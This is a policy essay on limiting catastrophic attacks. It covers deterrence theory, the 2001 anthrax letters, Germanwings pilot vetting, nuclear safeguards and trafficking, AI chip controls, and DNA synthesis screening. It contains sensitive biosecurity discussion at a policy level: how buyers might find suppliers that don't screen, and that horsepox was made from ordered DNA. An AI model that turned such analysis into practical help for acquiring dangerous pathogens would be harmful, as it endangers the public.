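A thief who could steal $1,000 and has a one in ten chance of going to prison will hold back only if prison seems worse to him than losing $10,000. A government can raise the chance of prison or make the sentence harsher, but police and prisons are expensive, so Becker did not think it should try to prevent every crime. As Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, the optimal amount of crime is the amount that minimizes the sum of the harm crime does and the cost of fighting it. That amount is well above zero for burglary but practically zero for an act that could kill millions, and the threat of punishment can't make such acts that rare.

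### Where the theory fails

One reason is that the harm a person causes can far exceed any punishment he could receive. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) studies this in civil law, where a person is "judgment proof" if he can't pay in full for the harm he has caused. Imagine a factory owner with $1 million whose plant has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A precaution that halves the chance reduces the expected damage by $10 million, but it reduces the owner's expected loss by only $10,000, because he can't lose more than he has. If the precaution costs $50,000, he won't buy it. Shavell (2005) adds that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do also take up risky activities too often.

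He was writing about accidents and money, so this is only an analogy. Criminal courts can also impose prison and, in some countries, execution. But someone who would already get the maximum penalty for killing ten people faces no further punishment for killing ten million.

The severity of a punishment also depends on what the offender minds losing. The Palm Springs bomber died in his own explosion. For anyone who plans to die in their attack, the left side of the formula is close to zero, however good the police are.

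Punishment also comes after the harm is done. This matters less for a burglary, because prison keeps the burglar off the streets for a while and the victim can usually replace what he lost, but nobody can replace a city. In the extreme case, an attack that destroys civilization would also destroy the courts that were supposed to punish the attacker.

None of this applies to someone who wants to live, keep his job and stay out of prison. If the American government is right, the man who sent the anthrax letters wanted these things.

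### The letters and the investigation

In September and October 2001 somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two United States senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, who had probably received mail contaminated by other letters. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution. The postal service closed two sorting centres, one for more than three years.

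Cleaning up after a handful of envelopes cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or more by one estimate. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) gives the FBI's figure of $1 billion. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* reports that researchers at Concordia University in Montreal counted $320 million spent on making buildings safe.

The inquiry was the largest into a biological attack in American history, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. It took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of investigators' work, or about 300 years of work for one person. Investigators interviewed over 10,000 people on six continents and looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects. For the first few years they didn't know whether they were after a state, a terrorist group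 or an individual. The letters appeared to come from Islamist terrorists, since the writer had put the date of the 11 September attacks on them and wished death on America and Israel.

The FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, became widely known in August 2002. He was innocent, and the government eventually paid him several million dollars to settle a lawsuit. Scientists had to develop genetic tests for the case, and the results cleared him. By 2007 the FBI believed that the spores descended from a single flask at the Army laboratory, kept in a part of the building that Hatfill had never been able to enter.

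Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had created and looked after the contents of that flask. Investigators checked the alibis, laboratory records and emails of the others who had access to it, and ruled them out. They also found that Ivins had worked suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. The department concluded that he had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins died on 29 July 2008 after taking an overdose of medication as prosecutors prepared to seek charges. The case against him never went to trial, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

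The FBI had asked the National Research Council for an independent review of its science, published as *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The reviewers agreed that the letters contained the strain the FBI had named and that nobody had genetically engineered it. But they thought the link to the flask was weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed, because the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from there but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility the investigators had not examined rigorously. The reviewers concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. They also found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the sender had needed.

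According to an archived Wikipedia article, *2001 anthrax attacks*, the FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone and that a combination of evidence had led it to Ivins. That reply is partly reasonable, since the reviewers did not examine the ordinary detective work and offered no view on anybody's guilt. But investigators focused on Ivins because the genetics had narrowed the possible sources to one flask, so doubt about the flask also weakens the rest of the case. Ivins remains the most likely culprit, but any lessons drawn from his role hold only if he did it.

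Suppose Ivins did send the letters. According to the Department of Justice, his life's work was heading for failure unless something unexpected happened, and an anthrax attack would make anthrax vaccines look essential. Two of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. On this account, Ivins was nothing like the apocalyptic residual. He had a goal, put a false return address on the letters to the senators, and took steps to stay ahead of the investigation.

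Becker's model fits him quite well, yet punishment failed to deter him. Federal law already allowed the death penalty for such an attack, so the punishment could not have been more severe. Deterrence was weak because he presumably thought he was unlikely to be caught, and for seven years he would have been right. He eventually came close to being punished, but died first.

### Checking the people who already have access

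If the threat of punishment won't deter a dangerous employee, an employer can try to avoid hiring him. Ivins had worked at the Army laboratory since 1980, with government clearance. After the attacks, Congress barred several groups, including people with serious criminal records, from handling the most dangerous pathogens, and in 2002 it required FBI checks on everyone who works with them. Under rules that took effect in 2013, laboratories must also judge whether a person is suitable before giving him access to a short list of agents that includes anthrax, and must keep assessing him afterwards.

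The early checks would not have caught Ivins, who kept his access for years after they came in. They mostly looked for things like convictions, and he had none. More thorough checks might have caught him. A panel made up largely of psychiatrists, led by Gregory Saathoff, read Ivins's medical records with a federal court's permission. It concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have kept him out of the laboratory, and that officials could have found it if they had looked. But the panel had the advantage of hindsight and accepted the government's view that he was guilty, and many people with a troubled psychiatric history never hurt anyone.

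In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended against a national scheme of personality and reliability checks for everyone who handles dangerous pathogens. It saw too little evidence that such checks identify future attackers to justify the burden on research.

The record since then doesn't show whether the new checks work. No American laboratory worker is known to have carried out a deadly biological attack after 2001, but such attacks were rare before then too. If one would happen every 30 years on average without the checks, the chance of none in the 25 years since the letters would be 43 per cent, so we could easily have seen no attacks even if the checks did nothing.

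### Germanwings Flight 9525

Airlines provide a better test, because they have vetted far more people for much longer and deliberate crashes are hard to overlook. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Lubitz had been through the kind of vetting that reformers want for laboratories. He had suffered from severe depression during his training, and the doctors who examined pilots knew this and let him fly on the condition that his medical certificate would lapse if the illness returned. The depression returned in late 2014. According to the French accident investigators, a doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but neither he nor the others Lubitz had seen privately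 told the airline or the authorities. German law protects patients' confidentiality and was unclear about when a doctor could break it. Lubitz also kept quiet, and he would have lost his career and much of his income if he hadn't.

Vetting can therefore make the problem harder to see. If people lose their jobs for admitting to an illness, those with the most to hide will avoid doctors or lie to them, and strict rules strengthen that incentive. The cockpit door, which airlines had reinforced after 11 September 2001 to stop hijackers, also made things worse because it kept the captain out. Measures designed to stop outsiders can give a dangerous insider more power.

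Russell Lewis and colleagues counted eight pilot suicides among 2,758 fatal American air accidents from 2003 to 2012, or about 0.3 per cent (*Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the United States*, 2014). All eight involved private flying. The country had roughly 600,000 licensed pilots at the time, so the rate was a little over one per million pilots per year.

The estimate for airliners is rougher. Between 1982 and 2015, at least some official investigators blamed about half a dozen crashes worldwide on a pilot's deliberate act, though Egypt and Indonesia disputed or did not accept that finding in two of them. Assuming there were 200,000 airline pilots in an average year, which is probably reasonable, the rate was again close to one per million pilots a year.

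The two rates are surprisingly similar, given that airline pilots face much stricter checks. A private pilot can also kill himself without killing anyone else, so we would expect fewer deliberate crashes on airliners even if vetting had no effect. But the counts are tiny, and investigators probably miss some suicides among private pilots, whose crashes get less attention. The comparison still suggests that even careful vetting of a large profession leaves a rate of such acts that isn't negligible, though it can't show that vetting is useless.

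The first worked example also used one in a million as an illustrative value of p. Here is what that value would mean for groups of different sizes if each person had the means to cause a catastrophe.

| People with the means | Chance of an attack in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

The rate for laboratory workers should be lower than for pilots. A pilot needs only a few minutes alone at the controls, while a biologist planning an attack would need to work for much longer without colleagues noticing, and could change his mind at any point. Some safety measures therefore rely on having other people present rather than on judging character. After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended always having two people in the cockpit, though they relaxed this the following year. A laboratory can forbid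 anyone to work alone with its most dangerous material. Such a rule makes an attack harder for everybody, including people who would pass any psychological test.

Vetting is most useful when few people have the means, as in the table's first row. An employer can get to know a hundred people, and a government can check them thoroughly. But a person who can do the work in a garage has no employer to vet him. Bostrom would add licences for amateur biologists to the screening of laboratory staff, but he presents both as partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

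### Who can still be deterred

Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that few terrorists fit the case against deterrence, which assumes an attacker who acts alone and has nothing to lose. Critics usually claim that terrorists are irrational, care more about their cause than about anything a government could threaten, and can't be found. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that an attack takes a network, including financiers, suppliers and local leaders, many of whom care a good deal about their lives and property. A government can also threaten the cause itself. A group fighting for control of one region may refuse to help a group planning mass murder if helping would destroy its own chances.

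This argument is convincing for organizations. Even Aum Shinrikyo took its weapons facilities apart in 1990 when it expected a police raid. States have even more to lose. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) notes that most states able to make biological weapons have chosen not to, because they feared the world's condemnation or harm to their own people. But the argument weakens as attackers need less help. If a tool such as an AI model could replace the supplier and the technical expert, a government would have fewer people to threaten.

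Deterrence by denial may work on some people whom punishment can't deter, because the prospect of failure may still put them off. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues base their whole strategy on this idea. They think punishment is inadequate against biological attacks, which can be covert and hard to trace, and that barriers won't stop everyone either. They would therefore also invest in detecting outbreaks and recovering from them quickly, so that attackers have less reason to expect success. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the think tank RAND also treats preparation for outbreaks as a form of deterrence.

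A defence deters an attacker only if he believes it will work. Aum's biological attacks failed repeatedly and the group carried on. Lone attackers may be just as bad at judging their chances, and a preparedness programme can't deter someone who has never heard of it. The programme would still reduce the harm he does, so the money isn't wasted if deterrence fails.

### Catching the right person

The most promising way to deter people who do fear punishment is to raise the chance of getting caught. Suppose a man thinks life in prison would be five times as bad as the attack would be good for him. By Becker's formula, he holds back once the chance of punishment passes 20 per cent. Attribution, the work of tracing an attack to whoever was responsible, therefore doesn't have to be perfect to deter him, but it has to be good enough to raise his chance of punishment above that threshold, and he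 has to know that it is.

Tracing a biological attack or accident to its source has often been slow. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 64 people. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, nearly twenty years passed before anyone traced the outbreak to an accident there. Newer methods look for the design habits of particular laboratories in engineered DNA. In a 2020 test, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9 per cent of a set of engineered plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that biologists use as tools.

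Attribution is less advanced than that figure suggests. Such systems can recognize only laboratories whose work is in their training data, and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public collections. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that the datasets would have to be ten to a hundred times larger. An attacker might also learn to disguise his work. The method depends on finding signs of engineering, so it would have contributed little in 2001, when there were none. Even if it identified the right laboratory, the police would still have to find the person responsible.

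CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was more optimistic in its April 2026 account of a biosecurity workshop. Because most experts expect biological attacks to be covert, it put quick detection and attribution at the centre of deterrence. It judged that the necessary technologies were largely available but not yet integrated. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues are more doubtful. They write that the United States has no working ability to detect unusual signatures that match no known pathogen. They also report that the federal government withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health in 2025, which cut the flow of data that investigators would need, although a court ordered some of the funds restored.

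Mistakes in attribution matter as much as delays. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist, and the sender of the letters tried to blame Islamists a week after 11 September. If investigators had believed the letters, or had wrongly traced the spores to a foreign government, the United States might have gone to war in response. A state that expects to be blamed whatever it does also has less reason to behave well. Pressure for a quick answer makes such mistakes more likely, so governments that rely on attribution need to be willing to admit when they don't yet know who is responsible.

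RAND (2026) divides potential attackers by what is likely to stop them. A lone individual with little money or expertise may fail if he can't get the materials and information he needs. A rich group or a state can work around such barriers, but the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught may deter it. In *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security News Wire summarizes RAND's work and even suggests that access controls might not stop states at all, and that states would have to be deterred.

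This matches the theory fairly well, since states and organized groups have more to lose than a person who has given up on life. But it leaves out people like Ivins, if the government is right about him. He was an individual, but restricting access would not have stopped him, because his job was to look after the material, and fear of punishment did not stop him either. Under any system of access control, some people must have access to what is being protected. For them, the remaining safeguards are vetting, colleagues who notice warning signs, and keeping the group as small as possible.

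## Nuclear material: a control that has largely held

The group with access to nuclear weapons has stayed small for eighty years and, as far as anyone knows, has never included terrorists. The physics wasn't what kept others out. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources alone, and within three years they had a credible design.

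The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or uranium with a very high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the fuel in most nuclear power stations is 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80 per cent of its money on producing the two materials and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

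This gives governments a chokepoint, a step that every attacker must pass and that few suppliers control. A group that can't build its own plant has to steal the material, buy it or get it from a friendly state. Safety therefore depends on whether a few states guard their material and refuse to share it, rather than on the restraint of eight billion people, as it would if nuclear weapons were easy to make.

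There were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium to guard worldwide at the beginning of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, sets a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a first bomb might take, at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. That is about one part in 50,000 of the uranium or one part in 71,000 of the plutonium.

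### Treaty, inspectors and guards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It recognized five nuclear powers, which promised to work towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they could have civilian nuclear technology. Almost every state has joined.

A member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration by measuring and sampling the material, sealing containers and leaving cameras running. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

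Bookkeeping alone can't meet that goal at a large plant. Suppose a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so somebody could take enough for a bomb without the accounts showing it. Even the American government's plutonium accounts for 1944 to 2009 come out 2.4 tonnes short, probably mostly because of poor measurements and material lost in waste. Seals and cameras can reveal a theft too small to show in the accounts.

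Inspectors can also miss what a state doesn't declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states can decline to sign it. According to Sada El-Balad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة.. وكالة الطاقة الذرية عاجزة أمام كوريا الشمالية*, an Egyptian news report, the agency reached conclusions about 179 of 190 states for 2025. For only 75 of them could it confirm that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 63, it could confirm this for the declared material but was still checking for undeclared activities.

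Export controls cover the equipment. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they should sell and on what terms.

Most of the world's weapons-usable material is outside this inspection system because the nuclear powers own it. By IPFM's figures, international inspectors cover less than 8 of the 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. About 165 tonnes of plutonium are under some outside monitoring, but this includes 15 tonnes in Russia that American monitors have a right to check but probably don't. The world relies on the owners' own security for over 90 per cent of the combined stock.

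When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of those guards went unpaid. The United States spent heavily on better security at former Soviet sites, and in 1994 it flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Over the next two decades Russia diluted 500 tonnes from its warheads, enough for well over 10,000 bombs, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Governments also converted research reactors to safer fuel, and states without nuclear weapons now hold only about 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium between them.

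Richer countries paid to improve security at the worst-guarded nuclear sites, and the owners wanted the help, which makes this a good example of how to deal with a weakest-link problem. The International Panel on Fissile Materials says the wider effort to get rid of surplus weapons material has since stalled. The United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025, and Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October.

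### What the trafficking figures show

The IAEA's database of unauthorized incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, based on reports from 145 countries. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 per cent probably did not, and the motive for the rest is unclear.

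These numbers sound worse than they are, because only about 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material, and that category includes uranium far too weak for a bomb. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which could be used to contaminate part of a city but can't cause a nuclear explosion.

Thefts and attempted thefts are a smaller group, numbering 730 according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55 per cent took place in transit, and that the material has not been recovered in more than 59 per cent of those cases, or roughly 240.

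Far fewer incidents involve material that could be used in a nuclear bomb. IAEA (2017) counted 12 confirmed trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2016. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994. But some of the seized material appeared to be a sample from a larger stock.

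Nobody can work out from seizures how much material is on the market. If the police catch half of all sellers, 14 cases imply that they missed about 14 more, but if they catch one in ten, they missed about 126. The IAEA says it doesn't know how many sales succeeded. The lack of large seizures since 1994 could mean that security improved or that smugglers got better at avoiding detection. Better security seems more likely, given how much governments spent on it. No group has used a nuclear weapon or credibly threatened to in more than thirty years, which is also some evidence that none has obtained enough material, since a group that had would presumably have wanted to do one or the other.

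### How states have got round the controls

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold other countries the means to make nuclear material. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, and he took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He became the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme, and from the 1980s his network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with centrifuge technology, using middlemen and workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia. Libya also received a design for a bomb.

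The network operated for well over a decade before American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

Khan misused access he had been given for legitimate work, as Bruce Ivins did if the American government is right about him. Export controls worked badly against Khan because he could buy parts separately from companies that didn't know, or didn't ask, what they were for. But his known customers were all governments, and Libya never got a working enrichment plant despite years of his help. He made the danger worse by adding to the number of states that might make the material, but he didn't put a bomb within reach of private buyers.

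States can also stay outside the treaty or leave it. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Members can leave on three months' notice, so a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then withdraw. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees 'concerning' rise in deployed nuclear weapons*.

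The most serious gap in the accounts at present is in Iran, which is still a member. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would normally enrich it further before using it in a weapon. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the stock was still unaccounted for in November 2026, and that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. By then the agency, which aims to detect a loss within a month, had been unable to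 check the stock for seventeen months.

Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In June the agency did not know exactly where the plant was. None of this means that terrorists have the uranium. The head of the IAEA thought in March that much of it was probably still at Isfahan, according to a headline in Arab News (2026), but the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of it.

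### What it costs

The inspections are fairly cheap. The IAEA has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN, and many of them work on other things, such as nuclear safety and medicine. The IAEA reports that its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023.

Diplomacy takes more effort and often fails. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. The treaty remains in force, but experts quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) say it has lost legitimacy.

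Efforts to stop nuclear proliferation have done by far the most harm through war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on the false claim that it had restarted its nuclear programme, and the war killed more than 100,000 people. Mistakes like that are part of the harm done by non-proliferation. The attacks on Iran in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of its uranium. Bombing a plant can stop it from producing more material, but it is a poor way to control existing material, which people can move.

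The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call these costs enormous. They add that once the system existed, governments did not have to rebuild it every few years. This slightly overstates the system's stability, since the Indian test, Iraq's secret programme and Khan's network each led to new rules, but the rules could stay focused on the same two materials throughout.

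### What a chokepoint needs

The nuclear case suggests five conditions for a chokepoint to work, and even nuclear material meets some of them only partly.

- Every attacker needs the ingredient. In practice nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, however much physics they know.
- Few producers make it. Fewer than twenty states enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so the others can watch them and put pressure on them.
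- Production is hard to hide. This was truer of the huge plants of the 1940s than it is of centrifuges, which fit into much smaller buildings or under a mountain.
- Civilians have little use for the dangerous form. Ordinary power stations don't need highly enriched uranium. Plutonium is harder to control, because some countries separate it for use as reactor fuel, and about 430 of the world's 570 tonnes are outside the stocks available for weapons.
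- There is no easy substitute, and attackers don't learn to manage with much less of it every year.

A single stolen bomb would destroy a city but not civilization, so a control that sometimes fails is still very valuable.

Some people hope to control AI in a similar way, through the advanced chips that developers use to train the largest models. Few companies can make these chips, their factories cost billions of dollars, and the biggest data centres are hard to hide. But civilian demand for the chips is enormous, and while the amount of uranium in a bomb is fairly stable, better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. Suppose the requirement falls by two-thirds a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold for control,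 which would catch more and more ordinary users. A trained model is also easy to copy, and with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, an attacker doesn't have to train anything. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay wide access to a new capability by a few months at most, and that one breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat a policy that relied on them. They may be too pessimistic about the most expensive models, since a rival that can't get enough chips will probably fall behind. But chip controls are much better suited to slowing down a large developer than to keeping an existing capability away from one person.

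## Screening DNA orders: access control with many suppliers

Synthetic DNA, which companies make to order, meets fewer of the conditions for a chokepoint than uranium does. There are many suppliers, ordinary laboratories buy from them every day, and an attacker may be able to get genetic material in other ways. Many biosecurity specialists still think screening DNA orders is one of the best chances to stop someone from making a dangerous virus.

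### What the companies sell

DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A customer sends a company a text file containing the sequence they want, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025), suppliers around the world do this routinely for research laboratories, whose work includes vaccines, medicines and crops. Buying a gene is now often cheaper than copying one from a sample, according to an article on the American defence website War on the Rocks.

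According to the same article, DNA orders are a good place to screen because only the DNA points to a particular virus. Hospitals and factories everywhere use the cells, enzymes and other supplies needed to grow one, so an inspector couldn't tell from those purchases what somebody was growing. The author, a researcher who works on AI and bioengineering, thinks tens of thousands of workers have the practical skills to turn DNA into a virus, though some viruses are far harder to make than others. If that is right, governments have little hope of controlling the skills, so control over the DNA matters more.

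### Horsepox

For most of the twentieth century, keeping a virus from people who would misuse it meant guarding samples of it. The clearest case is smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Officially, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still have the virus, which makes it much easier to guard than the world's plutonium.

In January 2018 the virologist David Evans of the University of Alberta and two colleagues reported in the journal *PLOS ONE* that they had made live horsepox virus from DNA they bought from a company, without a sample of the virus. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that poses no serious threat to people, and the researchers were working with a drug company to develop a safer vaccine. Another team had done the same with poliovirus in 2002, but the horsepox genome is almost thirty times as long.

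Critics said the paper would help somebody do the same with smallpox. Evans answered that the world had to accept this was possible and work out what to do about it. The experiment showed that locking up virus samples isn't enough. The genetic sequences of many viruses are public, so a skilled person who can't get a sample may need only a company willing to fill the order. Protection against smallpox used to depend on two laboratories, and it now also depends on every company that sells DNA. The experiment didn't show that an amateur could make smallpox, since the team knew this family of viruses very well and the War on the Rocks article calls smallpox "fiendishly tricky" to recover.

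### How screening works

People in the industry had anticipated the problem. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a London flat, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American research consortium EBRC. Such a piece is generally harmless by itself, but the story attracted a lot of attention. In 2009 five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes this as self-regulation, because the government had not yet issued guidance specifically for DNA companies.

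The company first checks the sequence, using software to find the closest match in a database of known sequences. If the match belongs to a dangerous pathogen, experts at the company take a closer look, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The company then checks the customer. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers like his look into the buyer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill a flagged order.

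The customer check matters because people who order dangerous sequences usually have a legitimate reason. A vaccine developer, for example, may well need part of the virus the vaccine targets. *Clarifying DNA screening* notes that American suppliers must also by law turn away people and organizations on the government's lists of prohibited customers. But those lists won't include a first-time attacker.

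Comparison with known sequences works less well for DNA that resembles nothing in nature, which AI tools are making more common. Companies decide case by case how to handle such orders, according to *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks. The American health department (HHS, 2023) advised suppliers to move gradually towards screening for any sequence known to make an organism more harmful, whether or not it comes from a listed pathogen. This standard describes the danger better, but applying it requires knowing what a sequence does, and biologists often don't.

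In published tests, screening has worked often but not always. When NIST, the American standards agency, placed twelve test orders, suppliers followed up on nine and processed three without questions, possibly because some suppliers recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening software could miss some AI-redesigned proteins, and screening companies issued fixes before the paper came out, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

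### What partial coverage is worth

Suppose that 90 per cent of suppliers screen and that their screening never misses anything. A buyer who wants something dangerous and picks a supplier at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding one that doesn't screen. If the first company refuses, he can try another. The chance that five random picks all screen is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 per cent, so he has a 41 per cent chance of finding a gap. In general, if a share c of suppliers screen and he makes k tries:

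**chance of finding a supplier that does not screen = 1 − cᵏ**

A buyer who knows which companies don't screen has no use for the formula, because he goes straight to one of them.

| Suppliers that screen | One random try | Five tries | Ten tries | Buyer who knows where to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |

Partial screening therefore protects much less than the percentage of suppliers covered suggests. About 99 per cent of suppliers would have to screen to keep a buyer who tries five of them below a 5 per cent chance of finding one that doesn't. Figures based on sales are even more misleading. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make genes, but that share mostly reflects where honest customers buy.

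IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy published in June 2026, sets a goal of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening orders by 2030, with 90 per cent recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to the suppliers that screen, then 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer would have a 28 per cent chance of success on the first try and an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

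The strategy proposes a partial answer, strategic ambiguity, in which governments and companies reveal so little about who screens that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. He would then have to guess, as in the table's middle columns, instead of going straight to a supplier that would fill the order. But honest buyers and regulators have good reasons to want to know which companies are careful, and any scheme that certifies the careful ones reveals something about the rest.

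Reporting refused orders to the police helps more. The calculation so far assumes that a refused buyer loses only time. If 90 per cent of suppliers screen and half of all refusals lead the police to the buyer, then on each try he has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, a 45 per cent chance of being caught and a 45 per cent chance of having to try again. If he keeps going until he succeeds or is caught, he succeeds only 18 per cent of the time (10 / 55). Without reporting, he would almost certainly succeed eventually. The police would probably catch fewer buyers in practice, but even a modest risk of being caught might deter somebody who needs several tries. Reporting would not stop a buyer who already knows of a supplier that doesn't screen.

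Competition makes the gaps harder to close. A DNA supplier that skips screening saves money but bears little of the pandemic risk, which falls on the whole world. Gammack says that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning business away. Because competitors that skip it may get the order instead, he and other suppliers are asking the government to regulate them.

Even so, 90 per cent coverage is much better than none, because some attackers will be impatient, ignorant or unlucky.

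### Which rules are binding

None of the main rules in force requires every supplier in a large market to screen every order. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| American national policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and the suppliers they use | Yes, as a condition of funding, with full force from October 2027 |
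| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 in the US Congress | Suppliers of synthetic DNA | No, both are bills |
| European Biotech Act | Suppliers in the European Union | No, it is a proposal |
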